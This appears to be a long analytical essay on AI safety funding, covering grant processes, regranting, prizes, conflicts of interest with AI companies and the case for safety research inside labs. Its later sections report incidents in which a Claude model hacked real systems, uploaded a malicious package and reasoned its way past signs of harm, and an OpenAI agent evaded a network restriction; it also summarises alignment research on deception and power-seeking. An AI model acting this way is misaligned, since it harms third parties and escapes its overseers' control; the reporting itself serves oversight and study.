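Before seeing the final grants, the critic guessed that they would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. That is one person's impression. As a simple check before finalizing the results, the fund could show each evaluator the grants that their own curves imply and ask whether they would defend those grants.

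### Recommended grants that never went ahead

The fund's totals were also far from its forecasts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) published estimates for each track, and Manifund later collected the results:

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
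| Simulated average evaluator | No separate estimate | $10.4 million |
| Total | $14–28 million | $63.1 million |

The estimates were made when Jaan Tallinn was the only donor, and much of the difference comes from Dustin Moskovitz joining later. But Tallinn's share alone, $34.1 million, exceeded the top of the range. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that its general rounds had already exceeded their estimates repeatedly since late 2022.

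Such a poor forecast makes the work harder to plan. The Freedom Track, whose main purpose was to prevent AI from concentrating power, had three evaluators. They prepared to advise on a few million dollars and ended up directing $31 million. If each worked the official 30 hours, they directed almost $350,000 per hour of evaluation, though they may have worked much longer. The donors may have had good reasons to trust the evaluators, but they could have asked for more evaluation once they knew how much money was involved.

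The company takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to arrange, and it can also refuse to arrange one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. For advice on disputed cases, it asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that these opinions were never binding, but that the company had mistakenly told evaluators the panel could approve or veto grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, accepted responsibility for the mistake.

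The panel has nine members, but only four have agreed to let the fund name them. The members are organisations that the company had previously recommended for funding or worked with. Three of the four named members, including FAR AI, received recommendations in the 2025 round. Members were therefore giving confidential opinions on applicants that might compete with them for the same donors' money. That doesn't make their advice dishonest, and they may know the applicants better than anyone else does, but the company should at least exclude members from cases where they would gain if the applicant lost.

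According to Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged in September 2026 that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators. He also said the company had declined to arrange some grants the evaluators recommended. The company doesn't want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. The critic had already complained that the rules were confusing and seemed designed to exclude many advocacy projects.

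A fund can reasonably refuse to support such work, but it should settle the rules before applicants and evaluators spend months on the round. Some cases will still arise late, as in October, when the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it considered contrary to its values. It had already paid him a grant through its faster scheme.

### Lightcone Commons

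In July 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a redesigned S-Process for several donors at once. Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or fund projects directly. Applicants answer four basic questions, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests. This should relieve some of the pressure that Mowshowitz and the critic described.

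Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly for people who are about to become rich from AI company shares. He argues that most philanthropists struggle to give money away well because applicants exaggerate, information is scattered and the best evaluators don't want to work for a single donor. Mowshowitz, one of its evaluators, adds that new donors often choose safe, familiar organisations or leave the money unspent for years.

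Manifund charges 3% on top of each grant, and evaluators receive another 2% of the money that goes through them. On a $45 million round, the evaluators' standard fee would be $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 people it lists. The pay lets them spend more time on the work, but it also gives them a reason to please donors and to recommend spending money they might otherwise advise holding back. A fixed fee for each careful evaluation would avoid this problem.

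It is too early to judge the grants. The organisers expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, then raised their forecast to about $45 million. They planned to make recommendations around 23 October but had published no list of grants by 1 November, although at least one recipient had announced its own award. They hope to hold a round every month, which would be much better than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's wait of over five months between deadline and announcement.

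### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgement. One well-informed person can fund an odd idea within days, without persuading a committee. If that person is wrong, the funder loses only part of one budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 regrantors, whom it calls speculators. Each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to spend on quick "speculation grants", and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, speculators approved more than $8 million while the main round's evaluators were still at an early stage. According to a copy of the rules on the Longterm Wiki, the fund later adjusts each speculator's budget through settlements it calls "impact futures". This could reward people who choose well, if someone can later tell which grants worked.

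The fund's figures for 2025 allow a rough check on the speculators. They had promised about $7.7 million in speculation grants to organisations that later received recommendations. About $590,000 of this, or 8%, exceeded what the full process recommended for those organisations. For example, speculators gave the Center for AI Safety about $434,000, but the final recommendation was $289,000. The true excess may be larger because the calculation leaves out organisations that received a speculation grant but no recommendation. It also assumes that the slower judgement was better. Even so, an 8% excess would be a modest price for funding good projects months earlier.

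A speculation grant is also the normal way to enter the main round. More than 95% of applications in past rounds had one, so the speculators largely decide which projects the evaluators see. An applicant needs to convince only one speculator, which helps unusual projects, but an applicant none of the 40 knows or trusts may have little chance. The fund could test for this by occasionally adding a few randomly chosen rejected applications to the main round.

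Manifund runs a more public form of regranting. Anyone can post a proposal, and each regrantor decides independently which ones to fund. Between January and October 2026, donors and regrantors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of about $42,000. Publishing every proposal lets other people spot errors and find projects to support, but it works badly for some research, such as a study of a security flaw that a developer hasn't fixed yet.

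### Open calls

An open call can reach people whom programme officers and regrantors have never met, but it leaves the funder with many applications to review. In 2026 the donor Anton Makiievskyi gave $1 million to grantmaking.ai, a new project within Manifund, which received 581 applications. Its first check excluded 143, and reviewers endorsed 91. It funded 33 applications, or 5.7% of the total, with an average grant of about $30,300.

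At least 58 of the 91 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Funding all 91 at the average amount would have cost about $2.8 million, nearly three times the size of the round. This suggests that a lack of money, and not only a lack of promising ideas, limited the number of grants. It doesn't prove that the round should have been that large, since an endorsement could mean anything from "excellent" to "worth considering".

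A funding call also takes up the time of applicants who are rejected. If each of the 581 applications took five hours, applicants spent about 2,900 hours in total, or 88 hours per funded project. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth about $145,000, almost 15% of the money available.

A short first form saves applicants time, because the funder can then ask for a detailed budget only from people who have a realistic chance. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a $10 million call, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. The foundation expects the first application to take less than an hour for someone who already has an idea. It plans to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

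Funders don't always keep to such timetables. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, closed two calls for AI safety research in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer. By 1 November it hadn't announced any winners, though it may have told them privately. A researcher waiting for a decision may have to turn down another job or let a colleague leave.

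Small grants are usually quicker. These times come from the funders, mostly through Manifund's summary:

| Method | Usual grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, run by a Manifund regrantor | $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Impact's career grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| Astralis and Macroscopic's call | $100,000–$2 million | Up to 8 weeks planned |
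| Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round | About $550,000 on average | Over 5 months in 2026 |

A small funder can copy the first few without much risk. If it makes 50 grants of $10,000 and 30 fail completely, it loses $300,000, less than many organisations would spend on one researcher for two years.

### Prizes

A prize pays for a result after someone has achieved it, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. It works best when people can agree in advance on what counts as success.

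The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering between $5 million and $20 million to frontier AI companies and others who start a system of independently supervised inspections, in which companies would help inspect each other's security before releasing models. The inspectors would look for risks such as a model escaping from its test environment. The judges can confirm fairly easily that an inspection happened, but it is much harder to tell whether it was thorough. They need to define thoroughness in advance so that a company can't claim the money for a superficial visit.

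The Corrigibility Research Fund gives grants and smaller prizes for research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Its first grant round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. By the end of September 2026, it had also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed research. The prizes can't have caused that research, but they are useful if they help good researchers continue or persuade others that similar work will pay.

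Prizes also favour people who can afford to fail. Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has a 20% chance of winning a $100,000 prize. Its expected income is $20,000, so a researcher without savings or a salary would be unwise to attempt it for the money. The prize would have to exceed $150,000 for entrants to profit on average, and even then four out of five attempts would lose money. Funders can solve this by giving grants to promising entrants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it will consider for its inspection prize.

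### What several funders protect against

Having several funders protects researchers when one funder changes its mind or closes. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. Its recorded giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and EA Funds, which ran it, closed it in August 2026. The departing managers said the closure was partly due to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, which the evaluators might like but their organisation found awkward to support.

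EA Funds replaced the old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which began with a full-time head and about $900,000. EA Funds set aside a further $2.8 million for the old fund's existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November. Several of the old fund's managers planned to keep making grants elsewhere, which preserved their knowledge but meant the same people would still make some of the decisions.

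Independent judgement matters more than the number of funds. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is about 22%. If they all follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 60%.

Having several independent funders also makes harmful projects more likely to get money. If three funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one approves it is 27%. Funders should therefore warn each other about specific dangers, such as a plan to publish a method for breaking into hospitals. They should be more careful about passing on a general dislike of an applicant, because one person's mistake could then lead every funder to reject them.

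Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are not fully independent of each other. They share Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors and have used some of the same evaluators, including Mowshowitz and Nate Soares. The Astralis Foundation is a more independent source because it pools money from over a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their staff. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers started another source, the GTR AI Safety Fund, with €50 million for the next three to seven years.

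Having several funders duplicates work. Applicants write similar proposals for each funder, and the funders may check the same references. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended funding for some of the same organisations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had to adjust its totals to avoid counting the overlap twice.

The most expensive duplication may be hard to see because it involves grants that another funder would have made. The critic of the 2026 S-Process worried that evaluators paid too little attention to what Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, would do. If Good Ventures would have funded a project in full, another funder's grant mainly saves Good Ventures money. That can still be useful if Good Ventures spends the savings well, but a small donor who wants to make an independent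 difference should look for good projects that Good Ventures won't support.

Funders can remove much of the wasted effort without having to make the same decisions. Lightcone Commons already imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more money for projects than Tallinn provided, so that other donors can use the evaluators' work. A sensible next step would be to share budgets, references and the status of other offers from the start, but keep scores private until each funder has made its own judgement.

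## When the grant money comes from AI companies

An AI company can make grants to outside researchers from its own budget. Grants can also come from a foundation that owns shares in the company, or from founders and employees whose shares have made them rich. All of this money depends on how well a few AI companies do, so funders with separate staff and opinions can still run short at the same time.

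### Grants, foundations and personal fortunes

Britain's Alignment Project takes money directly from companies. In February 2026, the UK government announced that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, enough to pay for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average award. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, but the announcement didn't give their amounts. It isn't publicly known whether any company used its right to score proposals.

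The OpenAI Foundation is much richer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the value of that interest. It also has other close ties to the company. The nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, listed in Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a director, along with the Alignment Project adviser Zico Kolter. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience team, according to Manifund. The team takes no applications for AI safety work, so researchers have to wait for it to contact them.

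Personal fortunes may soon matter more than either. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, according to the unsigned newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but they named no recipients. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, as reported in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Giving away 10% of it each year would come to $37 billion a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, assumed the same rate when he spoke of roughly $40 billion a year in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

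The 10% figure is the weakest part of this estimate. The OpenAI Foundation holds close to half of the $370 billion and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of its holdings. If it stayed at $1 billion a year and everyone else gave 10%, the total would be about $21 billion. Most of the money would go to causes other than AI. But AI safety is a small field, and even 1% of the original $37 billion estimate would be $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

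Timing is uncertain too. Altman said 2026 would be the wrong time for OpenAI to go public, according to Ynet's *סם אלטמן* (2026), while Anthropic kept its plans to do so. Employees can give shares to charity before their company goes public, but a research group can't pay salaries with those shares until somebody buys them.

### If the shares fall or a donor leaves

Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of shares in one AI company and gives away 10% of their value each year. It has promised $60 million to existing grantees for next year and plans to spend $40 million on new projects. If the shares fall by half, its budget falls to $50 million. Unless it sells extra shares at the low price, it will be $10 million short on its promises and have nothing for new projects. Ten foundations holding the same shares would all face this choice at once, so a researcher turned down by one would find the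 other nine cutting back too.

The Next Web argues that money for checking AI companies would therefore shrink just as the need for checks grew. Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. It would grow after a serious accident, but if customers had lost interest in AI, companies might build less and leave less to check. In either case researchers would lose their jobs, and the field couldn't quickly rehire those who left.

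This is mostly a risk for the future, because Coefficient Giving's money still comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. Donors can reduce the risk by selling AI shares early and buying other investments. Selling is easy for an employee with $5 million of shares but hard for a foundation with $167 billion in one company, because a large sale would push the price down.

Researchers could also lose funding through a dispute with a donor. Berger described Anthropic's future donors as a collection of individuals, so a researcher who annoys one of them can ask another. The OpenAI Foundation decides as a single organisation. If it objected to a group of researchers or changed its priorities, it could end all its grants to them at once, even if OpenAI's shares were at a record high.

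A grantee's accounts can make this kind of dependence look better or worse than it is. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The newsletter gets some other figures badly wrong. Even if these are right, the fall may reflect the timing of grants rather than the loss of a donor, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. Cash divided by monthly spending is a better measure of how long a grantee could survive without its main funder.

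### Grant schemes that companies set up

In December 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships. OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, much faster than most public funders make them.

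The topics closely matched the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, including interpretability and using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. Outside researchers had started projects around the team's interests just a few months earlier, a risk with any grant scheme tied to one part of a company. There seems to be no public review of what the grants produced.

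The AI Safety Fund had more sponsors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it alongside Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One group of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, received over $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. Their projects included Apollo Research's work on monitors that would catch AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims, and SecureBio's tests of whether agents could help cause large-scale harm.

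The Forum described a rigorous review but didn't name the reviewers. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body whose founding members are the sponsoring companies, took control of the remaining money. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

Judging by their titles, the 11 projects look useful, but none examines how the sponsoring companies behave. Perhaps nobody proposed one. The fund had asked for work on biological and computer security, AI agents and synthetic content, so a researcher hoping to check whether companies keep their safety promises had little reason to apply. A sponsor can influence research in this way without interfering in any decision. It can also protect its business through rules on who may apply. According to Manifund,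 Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, promised $5 million for safety research in September 2026 and accepts small startups only if they don't sell such data.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Funders can have ties to AI companies without taking their money. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, described in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked for safety research funding. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

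Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the $30 million more to gain influence than to pay for particular research. It thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that the organisations building it would then matter more than those that only studied its risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research. OpenAI had other substantial sources of income, so the board seat may have affected its governance more than the grant affected its budget.

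The page also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Those ties matter because Open Philanthropy said it relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best organisations to work with. It didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it asked, so an outsider can't tell how much of the case for the grant came from the recipient's own staff. The two may have been the best people to ask, since few experts took AI risk seriously in 2017. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

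People's opinions of the grant mostly follow their opinions of OpenAI. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky later defended the board seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. Those critics can argue that a respected safety funder made OpenAI look more trustworthy and helped it recruit.

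Judging either argument requires evidence about what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, and to conduct a thorough review after three years. It doesn't seem to have published one. Without that review, the fairest criticism is of the process, because Open Philanthropy made an unusually large grant to an organisation with unusually close ties to Open Philanthropy's own director, for benefits that are unusually hard to observe.

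### Funders with shares in AI companies

Several of the field's main donors invested early in Anthropic, which the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and also listed Dustin Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The announcement doesn't show what each of them still owns.

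In early 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up any personal profit from their Anthropic stake by moving it into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they did so partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The article, *Change agents*, estimated the stake's value at $500 million. The couple and their foundation own no shares in OpenAI. But their philanthropy is still tied to Anthropic, because it will have more money to give away if the company's value rises.

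In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its own investments, according to Manifund. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and expects to do so several more times. By default, it and Good Ventures will now donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy work doesn't depend on the value of companies the policies would affect. The charity says Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

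A malaria charity is a sensible choice because it has no influence over AI policy, but it already receives a lot of money from the same funder. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would give the charity $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If donated shares brought in $300 million and Coefficient then gave the charity $150 million less than it otherwise would have, Coefficient would have $150 million more for everything else. It would therefore still benefit from a higher share price.

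A public promise not to cut its malaria grants in this way would help, although outsiders couldn't easily check what it would otherwise have given. The words "by default" allow exceptions, and it isn't clear whether the rule affects the older Anthropic stake. A rule about shares also can't stop the person who chose an investment from wanting it to succeed.

### What the safeguards miss

Disclosure lets other people take a conflict of interest into account, but it doesn't change the decision. Open Philanthropy had already made its grant to OpenAI when the public learned about the ties behind it. Disclosure is also easy to stop. Open Philanthropy says it generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website.

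Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision, works better when that person is junior. If Karnofsky had recused himself in 2017, people who reported to him would have had to decide whether to put their own director on OpenAI's board. A funder needs someone outside the organisation to make such a decision. Recusal from individual grants also doesn't affect broader choices, such as how much to spend on work that AI companies like.

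A funder can refuse company money, as the Astralis Foundation does, and still work with partners who have financial interests in AI. Astralis's partner in a $10 million funding call, Macroscopic, invests for profit in the areas it funds. Refusal also means giving up a lot of money when company wealth is the fastest-growing source of funding, and it is realistic only if other donors give enough.

There are good reasons to want donors from outside the industry for work that judges AI companies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. It calls steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural change available. The paper also proposes a new monitoring body that would need such funding, so its conclusion is partly an appeal for money. Even so, a monitor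 that has to report on its own sponsors is in a weak position.

Blind pooling mixes several donors' money so that grantees don't know who funded them and donors don't know which projects they funded. The Alignment Project pools money but isn't blind, because the government named its backers in a press release. A company can also let another organization choose who gets its money. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund research on AI-produced mathematics through a $15 million partnership with the Simons Foundation, which will choose the recipients, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). Both arrangements make it harder for a donor to punish a particular researcher. But a large donor can still threaten to leave, and the Alignment Project would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI did.

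Evaluators can refuse payment from the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But it still needs the companies to give it access. The Next Web reported that two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could have chosen other investigators, or none. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to word its criticism carefully if it expects to need access again.

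Multi-year commitments protect grantees from a donor who changes its mind, provided the donor can't easily cancel. They offer less protection if the donor runs out of money. A three-year grant of $9 million, paid yearly, leaves $6 million at risk if the donor fails after the first payment. When FTX went bankrupt in 2022, its promises to grantees became worth very little. Paying everything at the start removes that risk, but the donor can then no longer stop a failing project.

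### Separating sponsors from results at the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) combines several of these safeguards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry created it in 1980, when they needed research on exhaust fumes that both sides would trust. The two normally provide roughly balanced amounts of its core funding, according to Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*. A presentation by the Health Effects Institute and MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute* describe how it divides the decisions:

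| Decision | Who makes it | What sponsors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the board | The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors have to agree on it | Approve or object |
| Planning five years of research | The Research Committee, with HEI's staff | Suggest topics |
| Selecting studies | The Research Committee, by open competition | Nothing; the board appoints the committee without their approval |
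| Judging the results | A separate Review Committee, which takes no part in selecting or overseeing studies | Nothing; the board appoints this committee too |
| Publishing | HEI, which publishes every result with the Review Committee's comments | Nothing |

The cleverest part of HEI's design is that one committee chooses the studies and another judges the results, because people who chose a study have a reason to defend it. HEI also publishes every result, so a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome one. The AI Safety Fund announced no similar separation between choosing projects and reviewing their results.

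The best-known test of HEI's independence came in the 1990s, when a Harvard study linked fine soot in the air to earlier deaths and the EPA used it to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard gave the data to HEI, whose independent team largely confirmed the original findings in 2000. Carmakers were funding part of HEI's budget at the time, so this is good evidence that the separation worked in at least one high-stakes case.

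It didn't end the argument, and some Republicans in Congress kept calling the research "secret science" because the public still couldn't see the data. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed it. Congress had asked about HEI itself much earlier. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, covered HEI's internal controls, the credibility of its research, its cost-effectiveness and whether it had reduced disputes over the science.

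The structure also has weak points. The need for both sides to accept the board probably favours moderate candidates over outspoken critics of either side. Sponsors can suggest topics, so they may still influence which questions HEI studies. According to Participedia, its other sponsors have included the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby. Government funding may not last either. HEI lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development as a sponsor, and in July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close that office.

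A similar institute for AI could take equal amounts from government and companies, under agreements of at least five years, and use two separate committees. But it would depend on developers for access to their unreleased models. HEI mostly avoids this problem because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust. Even if the AI institute chose its studies freely, companies that had paid their full share could block the most important ones by refusing access. The companies would therefore have to promise access along with the money, and someone else would have to decide whether a refusal was justified.

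## The case for safety research inside AI companies

AI companies decide who may study their unreleased models, and the simplest way to get permission is to work for one. Joe Carlsmith went to work for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous advanced AI might be.

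Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argues that some useful things are much easier to do from inside an AI company, such as setting an example of how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of that danger and supporting sensible regulation. He thinks the good Anthropic does this way outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also says a safety researcher's own work can be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good.

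Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, now works at Anthropic. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that humanity is taking far more risk with AI than it should. But he doubts that one careful company could help much by stopping, because competitors who don't believe in the risks would welcome its exit. He would rather the company develop cheap safety measures that rivals might copy, try out rules that regulators could later impose on everyone, and gather data on what advanced AI can do.

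Both men have reasons to defend the company they chose to join, so it makes sense to check their case against what company researchers have done. They argue that working inside a company gives safety researchers four advantages: access to models, computing power, a way to get their work into products, and influence over decisions.

### Studying models that nobody else has

In four incidents disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

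The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its actions, Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to call the systems real.

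Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, a failure it calls biased reasoning. Its researchers then looked for the cause in training data going back to the Claude 4 models. They couldn't find a single cause, but they found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem.

No outsider could have done this at the time, because it required private logs, training data and measurements of activity inside the models. One of those models was a research model that Anthropic kept for internal use.

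One objection is that companies could give outsiders the same access, and to some extent they already do. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, the nonprofit evaluator, at least eight weeks to investigate the incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a nonprofit.

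Outside scrutiny also improved Anthropic's work before METR published anything. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Staff found it only while collecting files for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

But METR arrived after the damage was done, whereas employees can watch a model as it trains and stop the run if something goes wrong, which an investigator on a temporary contract could not do. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

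The need for access is therefore a strong argument for doing safety research inside companies when the work has to happen during training. It is a weaker argument for investigations afterwards, which outsiders can do well if the company gives them access. Even researchers with full access may not test for the right things. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, because nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

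### Computing power that grants cannot buy

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities can't compete at the frontier of AI because the data, computing power and talent have moved to private companies. They would rather universities judge the quality of research and act as a counterweight to private interests.

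In Anthropic's wider search, software picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. If each review cost ten cents, this step alone would have cost $920,000, well above the average grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

A study from August 2026 is a better test of the argument, because part of it needed a company's resources and part of it didn't. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten failures:

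- telling users what they want to hear
- obeying disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempt. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

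The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. An agent therefore could not do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

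Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. Each had at least a year's experience and had published on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

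Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, but the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues see the study as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

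For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% with the human researchers' 20%, which is the average for six people's proposals. Using the average makes the difference look larger than using the best human proposal would. Anthropic says the agents' method did 20% better than that proposal.

The methods may also have made the models less useful. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but its samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

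An outside group could have afforded the main tests. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours on all ten failures would cost about $9,600, plus chip rental. The study's last experiment, by contrast, used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to fix all ten failures in it.

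| | Main tests | Test on Anthropic's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the agents trained | Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What the agents could change | Training methods and data | Data only |
| Time | Up to 48 hours for each failure | About 60 hours for all ten together |
| Share of the gap closed | 26% to 96% | 65%, against 72% for the released model |
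| Could an outsider have done it? | Yes, with a small grant | No |

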